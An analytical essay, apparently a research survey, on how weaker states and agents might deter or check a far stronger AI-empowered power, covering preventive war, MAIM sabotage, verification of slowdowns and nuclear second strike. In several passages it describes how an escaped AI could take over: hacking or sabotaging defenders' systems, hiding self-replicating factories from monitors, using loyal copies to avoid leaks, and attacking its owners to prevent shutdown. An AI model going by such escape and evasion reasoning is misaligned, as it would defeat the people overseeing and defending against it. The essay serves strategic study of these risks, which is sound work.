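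This would still be far more intrusive than monitoring nuclear weapons, because many laboratories have good reasons to make DNA, while few people have private reasons to handle uranium. The authors doubt that homes could remain fully private, since a small building might one day produce a substantial number of weapons.

The parties would next agree on rules for the machines that respond to a trigger, and publish the designs so that anyone could test them. The United States once shared with other nuclear powers its inventions for preventing unauthorised launches, reasoning that everyone gains if nobody launches by mistake. Any machine able to kill would carry a recorder, and its footage would become public after a delay, perhaps twenty years at first.

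All parties would then switch on their parts of the shield at the same time. If one part used force without a valid trigger, the others would combine to shut it down.

Suppose ten agents contribute 100 machines each. If one misuses its machines, the other nine have 900 to stop it with. But suppose it also has 100 machines in a place without sensors, and they build more. If their number doubles every month, they match the other 900 in a little over three months. If it doubles every year, as Binder estimates for an automated economy, this takes a little over three years. The shield has to find hidden factories before they grow that large. Big factories are hard to hide because they need power and materials and give off heat, but atomically precise ones might be small enough to miss.

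An agent could also openly grow too powerful for the shield to stop. If it owns 60 per cent of the machines, it can shut down any other agent, and they can't shut it down. The parties could cap each agent's share, but an agent that out-produces everyone else could build ordinary robots and arm them later. An agent might also feed the sensors false readings, causing the shield to attack the wrong party.

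The authors fear that the shield could become a permanent military takeover, partly because machines obey illegitimate orders that human soldiers sometimes refuse, unless someone has designed the machines to refuse too. The authors expect governments to deploy such machines before anyone knows how to design them that way. They would still try to build a shield with many owners, because they think the alternative is a system with no internal checks.

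### Policing attackers or protecting targets

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues for much stronger policing. The paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. No ball so far has been black, but one might be, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and one person in a million used one on a city, a world of eight billion people would have 8,000 attackers.

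Bostrom hypothesises that continued progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world gains two abilities it now lacks. One is policing good enough to stop almost anyone who prepares a catastrophic attack. The other is global governance strong enough to restrain states, which might face strong incentives to strike first with drone swarms, biological weapons or atomically precise manufacturing. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing cameras and microphones that AI monitors. If this cost $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1 per cent of world output.

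Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether such a system would be good overall. The system's main danger is that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. The system would take years to build, so starting only after a black ball appears might be too late.

A far stronger agent could provide the missing governance. Bostrom writes that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, one dominant superpower would be enough if it could impose safety measures on everyone else in an emergency. This might protect the weaker agents from one another, but it would not protect them from the superpower.

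*Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) describes a programme to speed up protective technologies, from better fortifications to vaccines. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". He objects to central policing on the grounds that a powerful AI could take over the police and use them to attack.

Buterin argues that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers but leaves everyone else's defences much the same. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors and filters in buildings. These defences don't have to be perfect, because an AI already in a strong position might not risk it on an attack that has a good chance of partly failing. But local authorities must run the defences independently, and the leading AI must be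 unable to hack them or persuade people that they are unnecessary.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that protection is better where it is possible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because nobody can wear body armour all the time. He also thinks a six-month lead would probably be too large for the defenders, since the stronger AI could find a strategy they had missed or sabotage their preparations. In the discussion below the post, Tom Davidson replies that six months matters less if both the defences and an AI takeover need years of physical construction.

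Davidson's reply is stronger for robots than for pathogens. Building millions of robots takes time, which gives rivals a chance to respond. An agent that can design a pathogen has much less to build, while the defenders still have to fit filters in millions of buildings. A six-month lead could therefore be decisive unless the filters are already there.

The defenders also need someone to design their protection. Abram Demski, another commenter, notes that in AI 2027 all the best AIs belong to one coalition, which could supply poor defences or none. Davidson suggests that human experts could list promising defences themselves and become suspicious if the AI left out a good one. That would catch some sabotage, but the AI could still leave out defences that no human had thought of.

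Buterin accepts that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even partly keeps up. The programme therefore also depends on technology spreading, and Buterin warns against treating open AI models as simply bad. If one agent is already far stronger, the others have only the protection they installed earlier. Filters and vaccines would still work against the diseases they were designed for, but they would not stop the agent from bombing buildings.

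## Can rivals stop the leader before it is too strong?

The weaker agents could fight the leader while they can still win, instead of relying on their defences. Suppose the tenth trader has grown as strong as the other nine together and will be far stronger by next year. It offers them generous terms if they leave it alone. They can accept, or fight now at even odds.

### Why generous terms may not be enough

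In the bargaining model of war, some deal is always better for both sides than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon argued that the lack of a world government doesn't by itself explain why states miss such deals. The commitment problem can, because a party that is growing stronger can later threaten war to get better terms.

Suppose the two sides share something worth 1. The declining side would win a war today with probability p, and the rising side would win a later war with probability q. War destroys a fraction d of the total, and the winner keeps the rest for good. Today has weight 1 − δ, and everything afterwards has weight δ.

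If the declining side attacks now, it expects p(1 − d). If it waits, the most it can get today is everything, which is worth 1 − δ. After that the rising side can insist on at least q(1 − d), since it could expect that much from a war. Attacking now therefore pays, even if the rising side hands over everything today, when

p(1 − d) > (1 − δ) + δ(1 − q(1 − d))

Suppose p = 0.5, d = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, so that attacking is worth 0.40. If q will be 0.6, waiting is worth up to 0.57, and the two sides can reach a deal. If q will be 0.99, waiting is worth at most 0.29, and no offer can prevent war. A deal becomes impossible once q will exceed about 0.83.

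The shift in power also has to be quick. If half of what the declining side cares about comes before the shift, δ is 0.5 and waiting is worth up to 0.60, even if q is 0.99. A slow takeoff would therefore give rivals less reason to attack.

Rivals also have more reason to wait if war would be very destructive. With the original numbers and q at 0.99, attacking is worse than waiting once war would destroy more than about 28 per cent of the total, and a nuclear war could destroy far more than that. But the formula assumes that a war now and a war later would be equally destructive. If a war now would destroy half of everything, while the leader's future weapons would let it win without any damage, attacking is worth 0.25 and waiting at most 0.11. An AI that seemed about to make nuclear retaliation impossible could therefore provoke an attack, even though nuclear weapons deter one now.

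People who accept this theory disagree about whether AI will have that effect. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that the commitment problem contributes to a significant risk of war before any state builds superintelligence. Fearon is less worried. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a nuclear state without advanced AI would still have many ways to destroy some of an attacker's cities, so being first to advanced AI would bring much less power over such a state than people fear, and stopping the leader wouldn't be worth a war.

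Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that decisions to attack depend on what leaders believe, so a government that wrongly expects q to be 0.99 has the same reason to attack as one that is right.

### Attacking out of fear of attack

Powell (2006) showed that much the same mechanism can cause war when neither side is growing, if striking first brings a large enough advantage. Suppose two equal sides are dividing a prize worth 1, war destroys a fraction d of it, and whichever side attacks first wins with probability f. Each side then expects f(1 − d) from a surprise attack. With d = 0.2 and f = 0.6, that is 0.48, so both prefer an even split. With f = 0.7 it is 0.56, and no division of the prize can give both sides that much. Each would gain by breaking a promise not to attack, and each knows that the other would too.

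Even in the milder case, where f = 0.6, fear of a surprise attack can start a war between two sides that would both prefer peace. This is known as first-strike instability. A side that waits and suffers a surprise attack expects only 0.32, while each side expects 0.40 if both attack at once. A side does better to attack first if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance that the other is about to attack. If the other side guesses this, it has more reason to attack as well.

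Software may make the problem worse, because a secret flaw in a rival's systems is useful only until the rival fixes it. But according to Fearon, a government that suspects intruders in its own military networks can't be sure that a complicated attack will work, which makes starting one riskier. This holds if both sides are about equally good at breaking in. An agent that could find every intruder in its own systems and disable its rival's systems would have little reason to hesitate before attacking.

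The same mechanism applies when states bargain over anything that brings future power. Powell's example is the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938, and AI chips may be a modern one. A state that gives up chips to keep the peace will be weaker when its rival makes the next demand.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The years from 1945 to 1949 are a useful test, because the United States had a large lead in nuclear weapons and expected to lose it. Some Americans wanted to use the lead while it lasted. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a realistic country would destroy an unfriendly power's ability to make atomic weapons before that power became a threat. In Britain, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. Francis Matthews, the US Navy Secretary, publicly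 called for a preventive war in August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, but President Truman rejected the idea.

The United States held back partly for moral reasons and partly because it had too few bombs to win quickly. It had 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949, a study for the American military chiefs estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not make the Soviet Union surrender or keep its army out of Western Europe.

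The inequality also suggests that the United States should have waited. Suppose it would have won a war with probability 0.7, war would have destroyed 30 per cent of the total, and the Soviet Union would later have had even odds of winning. With δ at 0.9, attacking was worth 0.49 and waiting up to 0.69. The Americans stood to lose their nuclear monopoly and become roughly equal to their rival. A state that watches a rival approach superintelligence may expect to go from rough equality to helplessness, which is a much stronger reason to attack. American restraint is therefore only weak evidence that such a state would hold back.

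The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years and one month. In July 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. If the American government had relied on that estimate and planned to attack just before the Soviets had a bomb, it would have attacked years too late.

The Soviet Union didn't attack the United States to stop the American nuclear stockpile from growing. It kept a large army within reach of Western Europe and built its own bomb with the help of spies. Mueller thinks China might do something similar with AI, letting American companies go first and then stealing or copying their results. Attacking those companies would then be counterproductive. But this strategy works only if the follower has time to catch up, and a fast takeoff might leave it only months.

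### Threatening sabotage

A state that fears a rival's AI project could damage it without starting a full war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that states should openly threaten to do this. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that seeks AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage its project.

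The threatened measures escalate. States begin with espionage, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs, and as a last resort destroy data centres or their power supply. With each step, they warn the rival that worse will follow if it continues.

Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it acts before its rival has the weapon. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison suggests that MAIM is feasible, but it is a poor guide to the risk of escalation, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both do.

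The threat works only if states can see one another's projects, can damage them, and have a shared idea of what would trigger an attack. Being able to damage them seems the easiest condition to meet at present. Advanced AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres that give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and security at most AI companies is poor. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building data centres far from cities, so that destroying one would kill fewer people.

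One proposed trigger for rivals to act is the point at which AIs develop the next generation of AI entirely by themselves. That point may be hard to identify. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research, and an observer in another country would see no obvious difference between AI leading 80 per cent of the research and leading all of it.

### Would the threat work?

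Michael Mazarr, who wrote an early critique of MAIM with two colleagues at RAND, doubts that states would carry out the threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and that if both stood ready to attack on uncertain evidence, one might easily do so by mistake.

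Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race itself. States already spy on one another's AI projects, and they would be tempted to launch the cyberattacks they are preparing even if no one had named the practice. They seem right about the temptation, but a government that announces a policy of sabotage gives its rival reason to expect an attack, and in the example above, a 20 per cent suspicion was enough to start a war. To make war less likely, the policy would have to reduce confusion by more than it increases fear.

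Mazarr and the other RAND critics also doubted that sabotage is enough of a punishment to deter a state, which loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, and so might as well try. Suppose a state values success at 100 and spends 10 on the attempt, and sabotage only stops the project. Trying is worthwhile unless sabotage works more than 90 per cent of the time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state would also have to spend money on protecting its project, which would slow the project down and reveal the state's intentions. If protection raises total spending to 30, the threshold falls to 70 per cent, although good protection also makes sabotage less likely to work.

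Visibility may be the weakest of the three conditions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the plan's proponents acknowledge. Satellites can find a data centre but can't detect a better algorithm. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised a related worry that AI might go from automating its own research to superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put that transition at months to years.

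Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, objects that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line and MAIM does not. Hendrycks and Khoja think vague threats can work too. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid failed, whereas an AI could start improving itself inside a data centre without anyone outside noticing. Even if the line were well defined, the rival might not know that the builder had crossed it.

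Sabotage may also delay a project only briefly. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a key assumption behind such plans is that stopping a project in time prevents others from building smarter-than-human AI. A developer that loses its data centre but keeps copies of its model and methods can start again as soon as it has new chips.

Even if it works, MAIM deters only the people who are building an AI. Once an AI is far stronger than everyone else and runs on machines its opponents can't find, threatening its original data centre would do little to deter it.

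### Protecting projects instead

Mazarr proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, gather better intelligence, keep up with each other in AI, and make their data centres and societies harder to damage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), two RAND researchers make a similar case for resilience. Their strategy is not meant to win the AI race or slow it.

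This approach conflicts with MAIM, which works only if data centres stay vulnerable. If one side protects its data centres while the other relies on being able to destroy them, the second side loses its only way to stop the first.

Whether protection or the threat of sabotage is the better plan depends mostly on the speed of takeoff. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and to reach some fields long before others, so neither side would face a single moment of defeat. In that case, protection would calm both sides, and threats of sabotage would add danger for little benefit. In a fast takeoff, protection would mainly help the leader reach superintelligence.

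### A race that neither side should want

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual case for racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. People who want the United States to race assume that the first state to succeed will gain a decisive military advantage. If that is true, China and Russia have a strong reason to attack before the United States succeeds. They might gamble that a cyberattack, or a few conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, would lead to only a limited war.

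According to Katzke and Futerman, the racing state can avoid this danger only if its rivals don't understand what superintelligence means, don't know about the project, or believe they could win the race themselves. The first contradicts the assumption that states are well informed, and the size of the project makes the second unlikely. In the third case the race is close, so the state that started it may lose.

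They therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma. Suppose each state gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 1 if only its rival races. A state that thinks its rival is more likely than not to hold back should do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone would be worth more than mutual restraint, perhaps 5, so each state would race whatever it expected its rival to do.

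The conclusion depends on whether governments see the payoffs this way. A government that felt sure it could fend off sabotage and control the AI might well rate racing alone at 5. A government that rates it at 3 mostly lacks confidence in the other side, and inspections could provide some.

### What players did in 43 games

Players of Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about the development of advanced AI, often failed to gain that confidence. Teams play governments and technology companies that compete to build AI as transformative as farming or the steam engine. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the three lead facilitators' impressions from 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

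In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Some used cyberattacks or military strikes, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. Stealing the leader's models or research was one of the most common moves. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn, so the race didn't always have a single winner.

Teams agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly in only a few games, and when they did, at least one team usually cheated. Facilitators gave almost every team about to deploy its AI the option to wait because of safety concerns. None of them took it, although many players knew about the risks.

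These findings rest on the facilitators' memories, and the game's designers wanted to make players aware of catastrophic risks. The game also has a last turn and conditions for winning, so players have less reason to keep a promise than governments that expect to deal with one another for decades. Still, players attacked because they expected to be at the winner's mercy, which is the reason the theory predicts.

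Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a good outcome often depends on an agreement that guarantees each state's independence after the AI arrives. If the losers believed the guarantee, it would remove their reason to attack. But a rising power can't make such a promise credible by itself, so something else would have to hold the winner to it.

### A slowdown that both sides can check

If neither side pulls ahead suddenly, neither has to rely on the other's promises about what it will do afterwards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the size of AI training runs, restrict dangerous research and track AI chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that computing power is the natural thing to inspect because advanced AI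 requires it and governments can track the hardware.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Fearon's paper, are sceptical of conventional arms control for AI. They argue that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to examine a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. Katzke and Futerman, however, expect a superintelligence project to stand out from ordinary AI. A limit on the size of training runs partly avoids this dispute, since inspectors would need to know how much computing a project uses, but not what for. However, it would miss dangerous progress that needs only modest amounts of computing.

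The most detailed plan is the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. The group, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Both countries declare their computing power and pause new training runs while they negotiate. When training resumes, the leading companies must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the goal as many companies in many countries advancing slowly together. The economy would still roughly double every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

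Cheating would be difficult mainly because a secret project would have relatively little computing power. In the scenario, it might have the equivalent of 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 0.25 per cent of the world's total of about 200 million. But better algorithms could make up for part of the gap, and a secret project could use the published ones too.

Each country would put nearly all its data centres within the other's reach, so that the other could punish violations. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Each country's chips would keep running only as long as the other sent them encrypted messages. If either country cheated, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the cheater's data centres. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls this mutually assured compute destruction a version of MAIM. The arrangement is meant to solve MAIM's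 problems of visibility and vulnerability by treaty.

Chips that accumulate during the slowdown could make a collapse of the deal very dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a runaway improvement in software about 5 times as fast. At that rate, a takeoff that would have lasted a year in 2030 would last about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. If the deal collapsed, each side would have much more reason to strike first than if there had never been a deal.

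The country that was cheated would also have to be willing to carry out the punishment. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would lose its own in return. China would also have to destroy American factories and robots, because they could quickly replace the chips. By then, factories and robots would make up most of the economy. Afterwards, China might be worse off relative to the United States than before. In the scenario, China has more than half as much computing power as the United States in 2040, but the stores that would survive hold only a tenth as much as the American ones.

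China might therefore prefer to join the race and hope to catch up. If the Americans expect that, the threat won't deter them. It would remain credible only if China's leaders were still convinced that a fast takeoff was more dangerous than losing most of the economy. Forethought suggests letting very reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but also the chance to stop a mistake. With a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, there is almost a 10 per cent chance of at least one within ten years.

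Much of the inspection technology doesn't exist yet. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan depends on monitoring about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but that core work on inspections is behind schedule or hasn't begun, according to the project's own assessment. Friedman adds that inspections can't give a country a reason to stay in the agreement once its leaders or its relative power have changed. This is the same commitment problem, although a slowdown that keeps the two sides close together would make it milder.

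Forethought leans towards limiting the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. If an agreement to do this collapsed, both sides would have fewer chips to race with. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware, and that people may find it harder to understand and control AIs that gain their abilities from cleverer methods than AIs that use more chips. Forethought isn't sure which route is safer, but would start with few chips because adding more later would be much easier than persuading governments to destroy chips they already depended on.

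## Can a much weaker party deter a far stronger agent?

If nobody stops the tenth trader in time, the others may still be safe as long as attacking them would do it too much harm. North Korea relies on this kind of deterrence today. The American economy is almost 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, but North Korea's nuclear weapons make invading it extremely dangerous.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in the 1960s why a weak country can deter a much stronger one. An army once had to defeat the enemy's army before it could do much harm to the people behind it, but a country with nuclear missiles can destroy a city without winning a battle first. To deter a stronger country, a weak one therefore needs only the power to hurt it.

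In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war. Suppose each side would lose 1,000 in such a war, and the thing in dispute is worth 50 to the weaker side and 5 to the stronger. The weaker side would accept up to a 5 per cent risk of war to keep it, but the stronger side would accept only 0.5 per cent to take it. A weak country can win such a crisis when its survival is at stake, because its rival cares less about the outcome.

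### What has to go right

For a threat of retaliation to deter an attack, the weaker party needs all of the following:

1. Enough of its weapons survive the attack.
2. They get past the attacker's defences.
3. The attacker believes that the victim will use them.
4. They hit the party that attacked.
5. They destroy something that this party values.

Deterrence then holds as long as

s × L > G

Here s is the attacker's estimate of the chance that retaliation succeeds, L is what it would lose if retaliation succeeded, and G is what it would gain by attacking. Suppose L = 100G. At s = 0.9 the attacker expects to lose 90 times what it would gain, so it holds back. At s = 0.001 it expects to lose only a tenth of what it would gain, so it attacks. The threat fails once s drops below 0.01, so an attacker that starts at s = 0.9 has to make successful retaliation about 90 times less likely. A far stronger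 agent might manage that, and it might also reduce L.

Even a country with plenty of weapons has trouble making its threat to retaliate believable, because retaliation can't undo the attack. A stronger opponent can make the threat less believable by keeping each demand too small to be worth a nuclear war. The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls this salami-slicing. If each demand takes 2 per cent of what a country has left, 35 demands take about half of what it started with.

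AI also makes it harder to retaliate against the right party. An AI could attack through machines it had hacked in a third country, which would get the blame. If the AI had escaped its owners' control, bombing the owners' cities might even help it by killing the people most likely to shut it down.

### Hunting for every weapon

If nuclear deterrence survives AI, the winner of the AI race can't simply rule the other nuclear powers. If deterrence seems about to fail, those powers have reason to take great risks before it does. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) sets out this dilemma, and there has since been a lively debate about which case is more likely.

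An attacker could try to destroy all of a rival's weapons, cut the communications that carry the order to launch, or shoot down whatever the rival launches. Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) argue that all three will probably remain too difficult (*Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, reprinted from *Foreign Affairs*).

Submarines are especially hard to find. Seawater blocks radar, and the ocean is noisy and distorts sound. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could look for them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the other side could play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers as decoys. A submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses just one submarine could lose most of its large cities.

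On land, Russia and China keep some of their missiles on trucks. AI could search satellite images for these trucks much faster than human analysts can. But the countermeasures are cheap: nets over roads, dummy trucks, and real trucks that drive faster. The RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks AI may help the hider more than the seeker, because it is good at deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports Geist's phrase for this, a "fog of war machine".

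Communications may be the weakest point, because a software flaw could affect many weapons at once. Fearon proposes disconnecting launch systems more thoroughly from outside networks. Some command bunkers are also 700 metres underground and might survive even a direct nuclear hit. Britain's submarines can retaliate without an order from home.

Nobody can rehearse an attack on all these targets. Suppose the attack has 1,000 essential steps and each works 99.9 per cent of the time. If failures are independent, the whole attack succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. An AI might raise each step to 99.999 per cent, which gives 99 per cent overall, but a president would have to trust the AI's figures. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could estimate the odds reliably, since no test data exist.

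The attacker might accept leaving some missiles intact if it could shoot them down after launch. If it destroyed 95 per cent of a rival's 300 missiles, 15 would remain. If its defences then stopped each one 90 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one got through would be 79 per cent. Some strategists think this changes little, because losing even one or two cities would be unacceptable. Others, including American governments over many years, have seen a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Both s and L in the inequality are now lower, but whether they are low enough to make an attack worthwhile depends on how much the attacker wants to win.

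### Cheap interceptors

The main opposing argument is that AI could make it affordable to disarm a nuclear power. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that this has always been physically possible but far too expensive. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of designing and making military hardware tenfold. Whoever leads in AI could then afford radar satellites that detect submarine wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

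Pimpale's evidence for such savings comes from two rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI made all of that free, production would still cost 31 to 51 per cent of today's total, so rockets would be only two to three times cheaper. A tenfold saving would require AI to remove roughly 70 to 80 per cent of production costs too. Pimpale thinks much of that is possible, because engineering and testing also account for most of the price of many components. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

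Even a tenfold fall in the cost of interceptors might not be enough to overcome a weaker state's missile deterrent. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million, and the cost of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold fall would only make an interceptor cost as much as a missile, and the weaker state could add decoys that cost much less than either.

Most interceptors in orbit would also be over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile takes off. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably stopping one North Korean missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors. At $100,000 each, they would cost more than $160 million, while the missile might cost $1 million. Launching many missiles from the same place would overwhelm them. A weaker state could also avoid missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered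 torpedo that can cross an ocean, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state might hide small nuclear devices inside its rival's territory in advance.

### Time to adapt

These countermeasures protect a weaker state only if it can deploy them soon enough. Nets and dummy trucks might take weeks, but submarines take much longer. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class submarine, which the United States began building in 2020 and is scheduled to finish in 2031. If a leader makes decades' worth of progress in those eleven years, the submarine may be easy to find by the time it is finished.

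The weaker state also needs to know it is in danger. It would notice thousands of new satellites, but might not notice an AI that found its submarines in data its rival had already collected. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a fast takeoff could change their conclusion, although they expect armies and governments to adopt new technology more slowly than laboratories invent it.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear weapons mostly give a weaker state time. China could use that time to improve its AI and protect its weapons. Russia has a large arsenal but little AI, so its position would gradually weaken, and smaller nuclear powers would be in danger sooner. This seems reasonable, since the physical obstacles look strong against a lead of several months but much less certain against one that keeps growing for years.

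Fear could make nuclear weapons more dangerous long before then. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the mere impression that a rival can find the weapons might undermine deterrence. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect that a frightened state might build more warheads, keep its launchers moving and let their crews decide when to fire. These steps raise s but also make an accidental launch more likely.

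### An attacker with little to lose

Most of the nuclear debate assumes the attacker is a state with cities to protect, not an AI with copies in many places. One reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that such an AI might accept losing 99 per cent of its own side if the enemy lost everything, because the surviving 1 per cent could rebuild without opposition.

If the survivors doubled once a year, as Binder estimates for an automated economy, they would regain the AI's former size in less than seven years. That is a short delay for an agent that cares mainly about the distant future. In Fearon's auction, a stronger side that would lose 10 in a war, instead of 1,000, would accept a 50 per cent risk of war over something worth 5. If the loss from retaliation (L) is smaller than the gain from attacking (G), even certain retaliation would not deter an attack.

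Today, an AI would find it hard to recover like this because its copies need chips and electricity. A war that destroyed most of the world's chip factories and power stations could leave the surviving 1 per cent unable to grow for a long time. Backups would lower L much more once an AI had factories that could make everything it needed, especially if some of them were underground or in space.

To deter an AI, the weaker party has to threaten something the AI needs. A desperate state might threaten to release an engineered disease it couldn't contain, but the disease would only remove the AI's human opponents.

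The same reasoning could apply to a state whose machines did all the work. Its rulers would no longer need citizens to staff the factories or the army, so if they cared only about power, they might be more willing to risk their own cities.

### The attacker's dilemma

Many breaches of a boundary would be secret and much smaller than a nuclear attack, and the victims would have to notice a breach before they could retaliate. Security experts often describe a defender's dilemma, in which an attacker needs to succeed only once but a defender has to succeed every time. The IRA boasted that it had "only to be lucky once" after its bomb failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984.

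In a 2026 essay, Naci Cankaya, who works on monitoring AI hardware, argues that a world of many powers can last if it creates an attacker's dilemma, in which an intruder has to stay hidden for the whole operation but the defenders need to notice only one mistake. If an attack has ten steps and the defenders have an independent 20 per cent chance of noticing each, they catch it 89 per cent of the time.

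Cankaya draws on the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. Cryptographers often assume either that everyone follows the agreed procedure or that some participants will do anything to break it. Aumann and Lindell studied a cheater in between, who breaks the rules only if the chance of getting away with it is good enough. Suppose the others catch a cheat with probability ε. If the cheater gains G when nobody notices and loses L when somebody does, cheating doesn't pay as long as

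εL > (1 − ε)G

If the chance of detection, ε, is 0.5, the penalty only has to exceed the gain from cheating. At ε = 0.1 it has to be more than 9 times the gain, and at ε = 0.01 more than 99 times. Better monitoring can therefore replace harsh punishment, which is useful when the cheater is too strong for anyone to punish harshly.

Another weakness of large plots is that anyone involved might talk. If 500 people know about a secret weapons programme and each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is over 99 per cent. The risk of exposure deters governments and companies well, but an AI could replace the 500 people with copies of itself, which would have the same goals and probably no reason to talk.

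A reader replied to Cankaya that a superintelligence could leave the monitored area. It might put a few machines underground or in space, let them multiply, and attack once it had a weapon that nobody expected. If ε fell to 0.001, the penalty would have to be more than 999 times the gain. The hidden machines would also survive any retaliation, which would shrink the penalty. The reader thought Cankaya's argument might still hold if everyone agreed not to build superintelligence. It could also hold for an AI that still needed human suppliers, since a new factory is hard to hide if people have to deliver the parts.

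### Hostages and bonds

If the stronger agent has nothing that weaker parties can threaten, they could ask it to create something they can. Rulers once did this by exchanging hostages. In 1526 Francis I of France, then a prisoner of the emperor Charles V, promised to give up Burgundy and sent two young sons to take his place in captivity. He broke the promise within months, and the boys remained prisoners for about four years. Francis probably didn't expect Charles to kill them, so the threat was less serious than it looked.

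A copy of an AI would make an even worse hostage, since the AI would lose nothing important if somebody deleted it. The AI would have to hand over something it couldn't easily replace, such as data centres inside the weaker parties' territory, as the two countries do in *AI 2040*. It might agree to this while it still needed the others' trade and trust, but it could later make the hostage worthless by growing elsewhere. If half its computing power is abroad and the other half doubles every year, only 3 per cent is abroad after five years. The hosts could also mistake a power failure for an attack and start a conflict by destroying the machines.

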